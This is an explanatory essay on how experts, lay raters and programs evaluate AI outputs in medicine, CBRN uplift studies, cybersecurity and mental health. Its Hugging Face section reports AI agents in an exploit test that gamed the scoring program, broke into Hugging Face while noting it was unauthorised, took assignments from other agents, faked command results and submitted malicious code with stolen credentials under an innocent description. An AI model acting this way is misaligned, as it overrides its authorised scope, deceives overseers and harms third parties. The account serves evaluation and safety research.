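*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presents EquityMedQA, a collection of question sets designed to draw out answers that could worsen unfair differences in health between groups. For one comparison, physicians, specialists in health equity and members of the public judged Med-PaLM 2's answers to 100 of these questions and 140 ordinary medical ones. All three groups used the same rating form, which covered six types of bias, such as stereotyped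 language or a failure to correct a prejudiced assumption in the question. The researchers used the public's ratings to study how people from different demographic groups perceive bias.

Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and health equity specialists in 22.0%. Both groups rated the same answers on the same form, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The two groups were experts in different subjects, and a developer who hired only physicians would have heard about far fewer possible problems.

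Across EquityMedQA's own question sets, physicians and the specialists reported bias at similar rates (14.1% and 12.6% of cases), so the specialists were not simply stricter. The two groups differed again when they compared Med-PaLM 2 with the older Med-PaLM on 1,061 ordinary health questions. Physicians saw no difference in bias in about 96% of pairs, compared with about 79% for the specialists. When the specialists did see a difference, they usually considered the newer model less biased.

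Whether raters find bias also depends on how the rating form defines it. In a study by Singhal and colleagues, physicians compared two answers to a question about why more Black women than white women die of breast cancer in the United States. Med-PaLM mentioned later diagnosis and more aggressive tumours, and Med-PaLM 2 added barriers to good health care. The physicians judged that Med-PaLM's answer omitted more, but they rated the two equal on demographic bias. Pfohl and colleagues define leaving out causes beyond a patient's control as a form of bias, so Med-PaLM's answer would probably have counted as biased under their definitions.

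Using the same form doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each item separately, either. Lay raters could score an answer high for accuracy because they liked its tone, much as the three psychiatrists seem to have based both of their harm scores on one impression.

### Which medical errors get past lay raters

The clearest finding comes from the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which lay participants called 87% of the answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy "valid". Asking whether an answer is valid is closer to asking about accuracy than any question on the lay forms for Med-PaLM 2 or the three commercial models. But the low-accuracy group mixed false statements with debatable advice, so the figure doesn't show which errors participants missed. The participants also read the answers without a reference and were not asked to search for mistakes.

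None of these studies measures how often lay raters miss an omitted warning, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, but they would probably miss omissions often. An independent investigator identified the three most serious errors in the Hannover service's replies, and all three were omissions. One reply did not mention that taking aspirin with tinzaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, raises the risk of bleeding. A senior physician had approved every reply before it was sent. If specialists can overlook such a gap in their own work, a lay rater without a checklist is unlikely to find it.

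In its most serious errors, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. A lay rater would probably miss both mistakes on a first reading but could find them by looking up the drugs. Lay raters may therefore be able to catch false statements about named drugs if they have a reliable source to check against, as the layperson in the colonoscopy study did. They would have more trouble with advice whose accuracy depends on the patient, because they would need to know which facts about the patient matter.

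Little is also known about how lay raters judge urgency and harm. Afolabi and colleagues asked only physicians whether an answer treated a problem with the right urgency. Lay ratings of clear steps rose with the physicians' urgency scores for all three models, but the correlation was significant only for Claude, at 0.37. This is weak evidence that lay people can judge urgency, because an instruction to go to hospital today is a clear step whether or not the patient needs to go.

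There is better evidence about what lay raters can notice than about what they miss. They distinguished Med-PaLM from Med-PaLM 2 on relevance and helpfulness, and ranked the three commercial models in the same order as physicians did on giving clear steps. They also reported that some of the answers physicians preferred were hard to understand, which matters because patients have to act on them.

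A fairly simple experiment could measure directly what lay raters miss. Researchers would take sound answers and plant one known error in some of them, such as an omitted drug interaction, a wrong dose, a false statement or advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Physicians and lay people would then judge whether each answer contains an error and whether following it could cause harm. Half of each group could have a reference to consult. HealthBench's physician-written criteria could supply some of the omissions, since removing a warning they require creates a known error. If the researchers reported sensitivity and false alarms separately for each kind of error, developers could see which answers need a physician and which a lay rater with a good reference could check.

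## Who can judge chemical, biological and nuclear assistance

A physician who doubts a chatbot's answer about a drug can look the drug up. Nobody can responsibly check an answer about making a weapon by following it, so developers depend on opinions about what would happen if someone did. Their safety policies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together under the abbreviation CBRN. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

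The rater has to decide whether the text is correct, whether it adds anything to what is already public, and whether a novice could act on it. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. A passage that matches a textbook may be correct but add nothing, while an original, correct answer may be useful only to a working chemist. An answer that is easy to follow but wrong at one step could waste an attacker's time and materials. In medicine, a rater usually only has to decide whether the advice is right and whether it could hurt the patient.

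Amazon's policy combines all three questions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) says a model crosses the company's CBRN threshold if it gives expert-level instruction that adds materially to public tools and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The consultancy Nemesys Insights put 120 biology prompts to Nova Premier and had three experts score each response from 0 to 10. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk (higher is more dangerous). A rater who checked only the facts would have scored these answers highly but learned little about how dangerous they were.

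Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. The experts had also said that the model should definitely refuse 44 of the 78 prompts. A developer can therefore find that a model answers questions it should refuse and still judge that the answers would not enable a novice to build a weapon.

### From expert red teaming to controlled comparisons

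In early assessments, specialists probed a model and reported what they found. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts first defined which information would be dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. Anthropic explains that an attacker often needs many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

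If an attack depends on ten pieces of information and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% accuracy, the chance falls to about 11%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the attacker can't notice and repair them, though a person with some training probably could repair a few.

Anthropic's experts found that the models sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, although not often in most of the areas they studied. The company thought the models could help an attacker work faster than with internet access alone, but that the effect was probably small at the time. It had no comparison group to confirm this, and listed measuring the models against a search engine as a very important next experiment.

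The research organisation RAND ran a comparison of this kind with models from the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 small teams play the part of attackers and write plans over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

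viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets a viability score of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The formula gives the lower score because a plan fails if either half fails.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model. The comparison group had only four teams, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers thought differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also judged that the models' worrying outputs mostly repeated information readily available online.

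OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, each working alone. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said the result was inconclusive. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet, while students gained 0.25 points. If that difference is real, the model was most helpful to people who already knew what to ask and which answers to trust.

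Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND and OpenAI may both have overstated their results. RAND measured how well teams could write a plan and OpenAI measured how well individuals could find key information, but neither measured whether anyone could carry out the work.

A plan may also score well and still be unworkable. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small experiment in which novices who used the company's newest model at the time did somewhat better than novices without it. But even the highest-scoring plan from a participant with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. A rater who only compares plans could correctly pick the best one without noticing that none of them would work.

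### How Amazon and Nemesys graded attack plans

Amazon and Nemesys later ran a much larger comparison, using a model that Amazon had not yet released. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-specialists to write attack plans for fictional scenarios. In three of the four domains, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. The researchers reasoned that complete beginners could not use a model's guidance and that specialists would not need it. They set no minimum for the nuclear scenario.

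The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- One group planned for six hours with a search engine but no model, then revised their plans for four hours with the model on a second day.
- Another group planned with a search engine only and did not return.
- The remaining group had the model from the start and did not return.

This design separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra four hours.

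Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. The technical panel had advanced training or long experience in the relevant science, and the operational panel had studied terrorism or worked in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, presumably because some people served in two roles. The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts judged how likely the authorities were to stop the attacker and whether the non-scientific work would succeed. Both panels estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

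None of the experts knew whether a participant had used the model, and staff removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". Two technical and two operational experts rated every plan. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a likelihood estimate, another expert joined as an adjudicator. Each plan received four to six ratings, which the researchers averaged.

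Averaging scores can hide a correct objection. Suppose one expert gives a stage a score of 2 because it contains a fatal error, but a second expert and the adjudicator both miss the error and give it an 8. The average is 6, a respectable score for a stage that would fail. Adjudication guards against careless or eccentric ratings, but not against a mistake that most specialists overlook.

The instructions also asked experts to make some allowance for the participants' limited time. A plan written in short notes could still score well for completeness if the expert was fairly certain the writer could have supplied more detail. To score such a plan, the expert had to judge both the text and what a writer with little training probably knew.

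### Expert-level instruction without added capability

Gupta and colleagues set a fairly demanding rule for "material uplift". The model had to improve at least one measure by a statistically significant amount, after correction for multiple comparisons, and by at least 10% of the scale (one point on an 11-point scale). Both conditions had to hold for plans written with the model from the start and for plans revised with it.

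Experts separately rated the instruction in the model-assisted plans as far below, near, at or above expert level. The benchmark for expert level was a person with a PhD and experience teaching technical subjects to non-experts.

| Domain | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift | Average chance of success, technical panel | Average chance of success, operational panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
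| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% | 14% |

The chances of success apply to model-assisted plans. Success means delivering the weapon in the first three domains and delivering stolen material in the nuclear domain.

Experts gave the chemical and radiological plans almost the same ratings for instruction, but only the radiological plans met the rule for uplift. A developer who asked experts only whether the model sounded like an expert would have treated the two domains alike. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and does not distinguish the dangerous cases.

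Several things could explain why the chemical plans scored so well for instruction without showing uplift. Participants with a search engine may have found material that was just as good. The study can't test this directly, because experts applied the instruction scale only to model-assisted plans. If 65% of the search-engine plans would also have reached expert level, the model's 69% would be only a small improvement. Participants may also have received good instruction but failed to turn it into a workable plan, which would fit the technical panel's estimate of an 11% chance of success. Finally, the model may still have had some effect despite missing the threshold, since the operational quality of revised chemical plans came close to it.

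The two panels also disagreed about how dangerous the same biological plans were. The technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. Amazon's threshold for this measure was 4%. The researchers compared the lower figure with the threshold, so the biological plans counted as below it. For radiological plans, both panels gave an average of 21%.

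These percentages should not be taken too literally, because nobody carried out the plans and, as the researchers acknowledge, the experts' estimates are projections. The technical panel gave chemical plans the same 11% chance of delivering a weapon as of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivered weapon would have the intended effect. In the historical records that Gupta and colleagues used to set their thresholds, attackers used a chemical agent in 214 cases and caused 100 or more casualties in only 11 of them, or about 5%. The comparison is rough because the fictional attackers were aiming for mass casualties and many real ones may not have been.

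Amazon added safeguards for radiological topics, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model then fell below the thresholds in a follow-up test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys exercise with nearly 800 participants that also found uplift only in the radiological domain. This may be the same exercise that Gupta and colleagues describe, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

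### What experts predicted and what novices did

Experts who judge whether a novice could act on an answer are predicting how novices behave. A laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site made it possible to check some predictions of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

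Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before anyone knew these results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with what happened:

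| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists presumably knew the laboratory work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the results. They expected more than four times as many unaided novices to succeed as actually did. People who have used a technique for years may forget how hard it was to learn, although the survey did not test this explanation. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so another survey could rank them differently.

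The virologists better predicted how much the models would help. Their median forecasts imply that a third more novices would succeed with a model than without one, while the superforecasters' imply twice as many. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models raised success on the core tasks by a factor of 1.32. The plausible range was 0.69 to 2.35, so the models may have had no effect, or a larger one than either group expected. On this evidence, the virologists' main mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed, and they may have been about right on the relative benefit of a model.

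Experts also had trouble predicting which tasks would stop beginners. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, but they write that the work proved considerably harder than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested. Growing cells was easier than they expected. In the internet-only group, 55% managed it, even though people traditionally learn the skills from a mentor. An expert who marks an answer as dangerous because it helps with the "hard" step could therefore have misjudged which step is hard.

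The trial can't rule out that models help novices. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and it used models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed. It is still much better evidence about what novices can do than an expert's reading of a transcript.

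The trial did not ask participants to rate the models' answers, but their behaviour in one task suggests how well they judged those answers. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next.

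### Novices' judgment on computer-based tasks

Models made a much clearer difference when novices only had to produce answers on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biosecurity-relevant biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

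Four of the tests also had scores from experts who used the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of them, including a test of practical virology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the time limit may explain part of the difference. Still, a novice with a model can now answer some specialist questions as well as an expert. This makes it harder for a rater to infer from a well-informed answer that its author could do the work.

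The study also has the most direct evidence on whether novices can tell right answers from wrong ones. Novices who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average with models and about 35% without them. Most participants with models (83.1%) had tried to verify what the models told them, so their overconfidence did not come simply from accepting answers unchecked.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, and the best model alone scored 49%. Some novices may have asked poor questions or used a weaker model, but others probably rejected correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. One would expect the opposite if the novices had been good at catching the models' mistakes.

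These results come from problems with known answers, and nobody had to carry out a laboratory procedure. A high score shows that a novice can obtain useful information, which is only part of being able to act on it. The participants were also solving problems, not screening a model's outputs, and they might have judged more carefully if paid to look for errors.

### Whether lay raters could make these judgments

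None of these studies had lay people and domain experts rate the same hazardous outputs, so the claim that only experts can judge CBRN assistance is an inference. The three specialists who scored answers for *FUSE* agreed closely on harm, but this doesn't show that their expertise was necessary, because lay raters did not score those answers and might have reached similar verdicts.

The two panels in the study by Gupta and colleagues come closest to a comparison of expert and lay judges. Most of the operational experts were probably not trained in biology, and they gave biological plans a several times higher chance of causing mass casualties than the technical experts did. They may have missed scientific errors that would make the plans fail, but they also specialised in how attackers operate and may have had good reasons to be more worried. Raters with no relevant expertise might differ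 from both panels.

A direct comparison of experts and lay raters would be hard to run safely, because the researchers would have to show dangerous text to many people. Anthropic considers even its experts' findings so sensitive that it recommends working only with trusted partners under strong security. Researchers could use harmless laboratory procedures instead. The benchmark ProtocolQA contains 108 questions about published procedures into which its creators inserted an error, and both biologists and lay people could try to find the errors. This would measure how well each group judges correctness, but not how well it judges whether an answer adds to what is public or could help an attacker.

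The inference is strongest for correctness. Novices were often certain of wrong answers, and access to models did not make them better at choosing the right laboratory materials. It seems easier for a lay rater to check whether information is already public, since anyone can search for a sentence. But a rater who finds nothing may have used the wrong terms. A model can also help by combining facts that are each easy to find but scattered across many sources, and recognising that help takes knowledge of the field.

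Experts are less qualified to judge whether a novice could act on an answer. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do in the laboratory, and the survey's superforecasters, recruited for their forecasting record, came closer. Lay people can provide better evidence by attempting the work under supervision than by rating the text, because a trial shows where they get stuck. Developers will still need experts' estimates between trials, because eight weeks in a laboratory is too long to wait for every new model.

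## Computer security, where many outputs can be tested by running them

Many claims about software can be tested in minutes, whereas a laboratory trial takes weeks to show whether novices can follow a model's advice. To test a model's claim that a certain file will crash a video player, anyone can open the file on a spare computer and see whether the player crashes. This part of the work needs no rater, because nobody has to decide whether the model's explanation sounds right.

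### Claims that a program can check

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a new model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. The model read a program's source code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. If it found something, it wrote a report with an example that triggered the flaw.

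Many of these flaws were errors in how a program uses memory. A standard tool called Address Sanitizer detects such errors as the program runs, and Carlini and colleagues say it separates real flaws from invented ones perfectly. Anthropic reported 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 proved to be real.

Other kinds of flaw are harder to detect automatically. For example, a shop's website might let one customer open another customer's invoices. Nothing crashes, and the code runs as written. A program can catch the problem only if someone has already specified that invoices are private.

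Programs can also check whether a whole attack succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps to take data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and a model's score rises with each one it reaches.

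AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. Raters did not have to estimate whether the attack would work, unlike the experts who graded plans for biological attacks. Specialists still had to design the network and decide what counted as a step, but they could then reuse their work for every new model.

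A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a newer model, succeeded 181 times in 250 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. A tester with only Opus 4.6 might have concluded that the flaws were almost impossible to exploit.

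AISI had a similar problem with a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and did not complete the simulation. The score alone would have suggested that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Someone had to check where it stopped to see that the test had hardly measured that ability.

### What the simulated network leaves out

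AISI's network had no staff watching for intruders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use. Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Even a small chance of detection at each step could matter a great deal over 32 steps. Suppose a model carries out every step correctly, but defenders have a 1% chance of noticing it at each one. If those chances are independent, the model will finish unnoticed about 72% of the time (0.99³²). With a 5% chance per step, this falls to about 19% (0.95³²). These rates are invented, and only someone who has defended real networks could say which is more realistic, or whether defenders would react in time.

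AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A program could then record whether the defenders caught the model. Specialists would still have to judge whether the simulated defenders behaved like real ones.

### Working code that is not secure

Developers also need to know whether the code a model writes is safe to use. Running the code is less helpful for judging this, because people usually test whether a program does what they want, but to test its security they have to know what an attacker might try.

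*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that works but is insecure. An app that opens an encrypted connection should check the server's certificate, which is a digital proof of identity. If the code accepts any certificate, the app connects normally and passes ordinary tests, but an attacker can pose as the server and read the user's data.

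In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave five programming tasks to 47 people, most of them university students. Participants did not need any knowledge of security. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 worked without one. Two raters judged the security of each solution by hand, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 depending on the task.

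| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Limit file access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the remaining task were mixed. On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure. One participant received message-signing code that worked but was insecure. The participant added a missing line, wrote some tests, saw the code pass them and submitted it.

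The assistant's effect on the code is less certain than its effect on confidence. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, participants who had never taken a security course had about half the odds of writing a secure solution than those who had (p = 0.049), which suggests that some training helps.

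Later research has used newer tools and more experienced people. Mousavi and colleagues hired 44 professional developers, told them that the security of their code would be assessed, and had each complete one task with GitHub's Copilot assistant and another without it. Copilot helped the developers write code that worked, but did not significantly improve its security. Only two developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. Copilot was running GPT-4o. A current assistant might write safer code, but that wouldn't make developers better at noticing insecure code.

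Developers who worry about security may still fail to check for it. Most of the 14 participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet while programming, none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems that nobody had pointed out. This held regardless of experience.

Like the novices in the biology tests, these people were not hired mainly to look for errors, and the researchers did not ask security specialists to judge the same code. Still, a developer's belief that code is secure seems to be a poor label, even when the developer programs for a living and has run the code.

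### How severe a flaw is

Once a test has shown that a flaw is real, someone has to decide how serious it is. The people who maintain the software need to know what to fix first, and a company assessing a model needs to know whether the model is finding dangerous flaws or trivial ones.

A program can partly assess how severe a flaw is. Anthropic grades the crashes its models cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the target program. But severity also depends on where people run the software, what access an attacker needs and what the attacker could reach from there. Help Net Security notes that these factors are hard to determine from source code.

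Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. A specially made video could crash the program, which proved the flaw existed. But Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because they thought an attacker would struggle to do anything more useful with it. Their judgement is an expert's prediction, like a biologist's prediction that a novice would fail at a certain step.

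Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check its model's reports of software flaws before sending them to the software's maintainers. Anthropic, which was evaluating its own model, reported that the contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reviewed reports and were within one level in 98%. It acknowledged that it could not be certain how severe the thousands of unreviewed flaws were.

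Tom's Hardware criticised the company for extrapolating from only 198 reviews. A random sample of that size would put the true rate of agreement within about four percentage points of 89%, so the sample's size is probably not the main problem. But Anthropic sends its highest-severity findings for review first, so the sample may not have been random. If the model rated most of the sampled findings "critical", much of the agreement could be due to chance. The contractors would also have been more likely to agree with the model if they saw its rating before choosing their own.

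TechRadar later reported that independent security researchers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The model's exact ratings therefore matched theirs at most 62.4% of the time, or about 69% if false reports are excluded, well below the earlier 89%. The reviewers and the mix of software may have differed, so the model did not necessarily get worse.

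Help Net Security also describes 27 findings in which 14 severity ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. A maintainer who worked through these findings in order of the model's ratings would have spent time on minor flaws before reaching more serious ones. A model can be useful for finding problems and still exaggerate them, and the grader in *FUSE* similarly scored harmful answers higher than experts did.

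Specialists may also disagree with each other. Anthropic's public dashboard of reported flaws lists separate severity ratings from the model, the outside security firm and the software's maintainer, which keeps any disagreement visible. The ratings may differ because the maintainer knows that hardly anyone turns on the affected feature, or because the security firm knows how attackers have used similar flaws elsewhere.

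### Permission and motive in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) Logs can show which computers the agents entered, but not whether the agents recognised that they had no permission or what goal they were pursuing.

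The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. A scoring program could check the code automatically. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right codes without breaking in as instructed. So a correct code no longer proved that an agent had done the task.

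METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

The three investigators couldn't have read all the records themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the records averaged just one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years. So they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search the records, label behaviour and pick out passages for them to read. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

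The passages they read were fairly clear about permission. Several agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised, then carried on. But agents on the message board also gave each other assignments, and METR thinks some may have taken these as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents. A reader therefore has to decide whether an agent was knowingly ignoring its orders or had started taking new ones from the group.

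GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. When asked for each agent's main motive, it put about 60% in the first category and 30% in the second. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, but said that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had not carefully checked the labels.

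The definition used could also change a result considerably. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own records under a strict definition, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The investigators made mistakes that they corrected after reading more. They thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. GPT-5.6 Sol left out a large amount of data from an early chart and described nonexistent differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

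GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to read the records because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled METR. The records were also not fully reliable, because at least 96 contained command results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed them.

METR could objectively check whether any records were missing. It took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely or known author. It had no such check for the agents' motives, because the main evidence was what the agents had written about their own reasoning.

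METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without the model. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation that included these causes could take weeks or months.

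## Whether experts agree, and know enough, to set the standard

Running a program can show whether a software flaw is real, but no such test exists for most answers about health or distress. Developers instead rely on specialists, who either rate the answers directly or write rubrics for an automated grader. With both methods, specialist judgment may be an unreliable standard, because equally qualified specialists can want different things from an answer, and because a model's answer can include correct information that the person checking it doesn't know.

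### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on problems from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected answers to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

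| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues follow a guideline that classifies agreement below 0.40 as poor. For a single rater, every factor fell below that level, and the two harm factors were among the three lowest.

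The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some dangerous topics. The researchers measured disagreement by mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which is 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5 and 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5. The deviation was 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most contested topics, although the deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but fairly small, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.26 points.

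Deviations of about half a point seem modest for such low ICCs. But an ICC can be low even when raters differ little, because it falls when the answers are similar in quality. The chatbots probably handled many of the messages reasonably well, so the ICCs may exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed.

The differences in strictness are harder to dismiss. Expert A's scores averaged 4.19, Expert B's 3.76 and Expert C's 3.64. The widest gap was on boundaries, meaning whether the chatbot made its limits clear. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. A constant gap in strictness can push alpha below zero, and the slightly positive ICC suggests that this happened here, although Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low.

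In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. Expert C also gave a high mark for boundaries only if the answer included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI, while Expert A required only that it suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call these approaches safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed, and consider all three legitimate.

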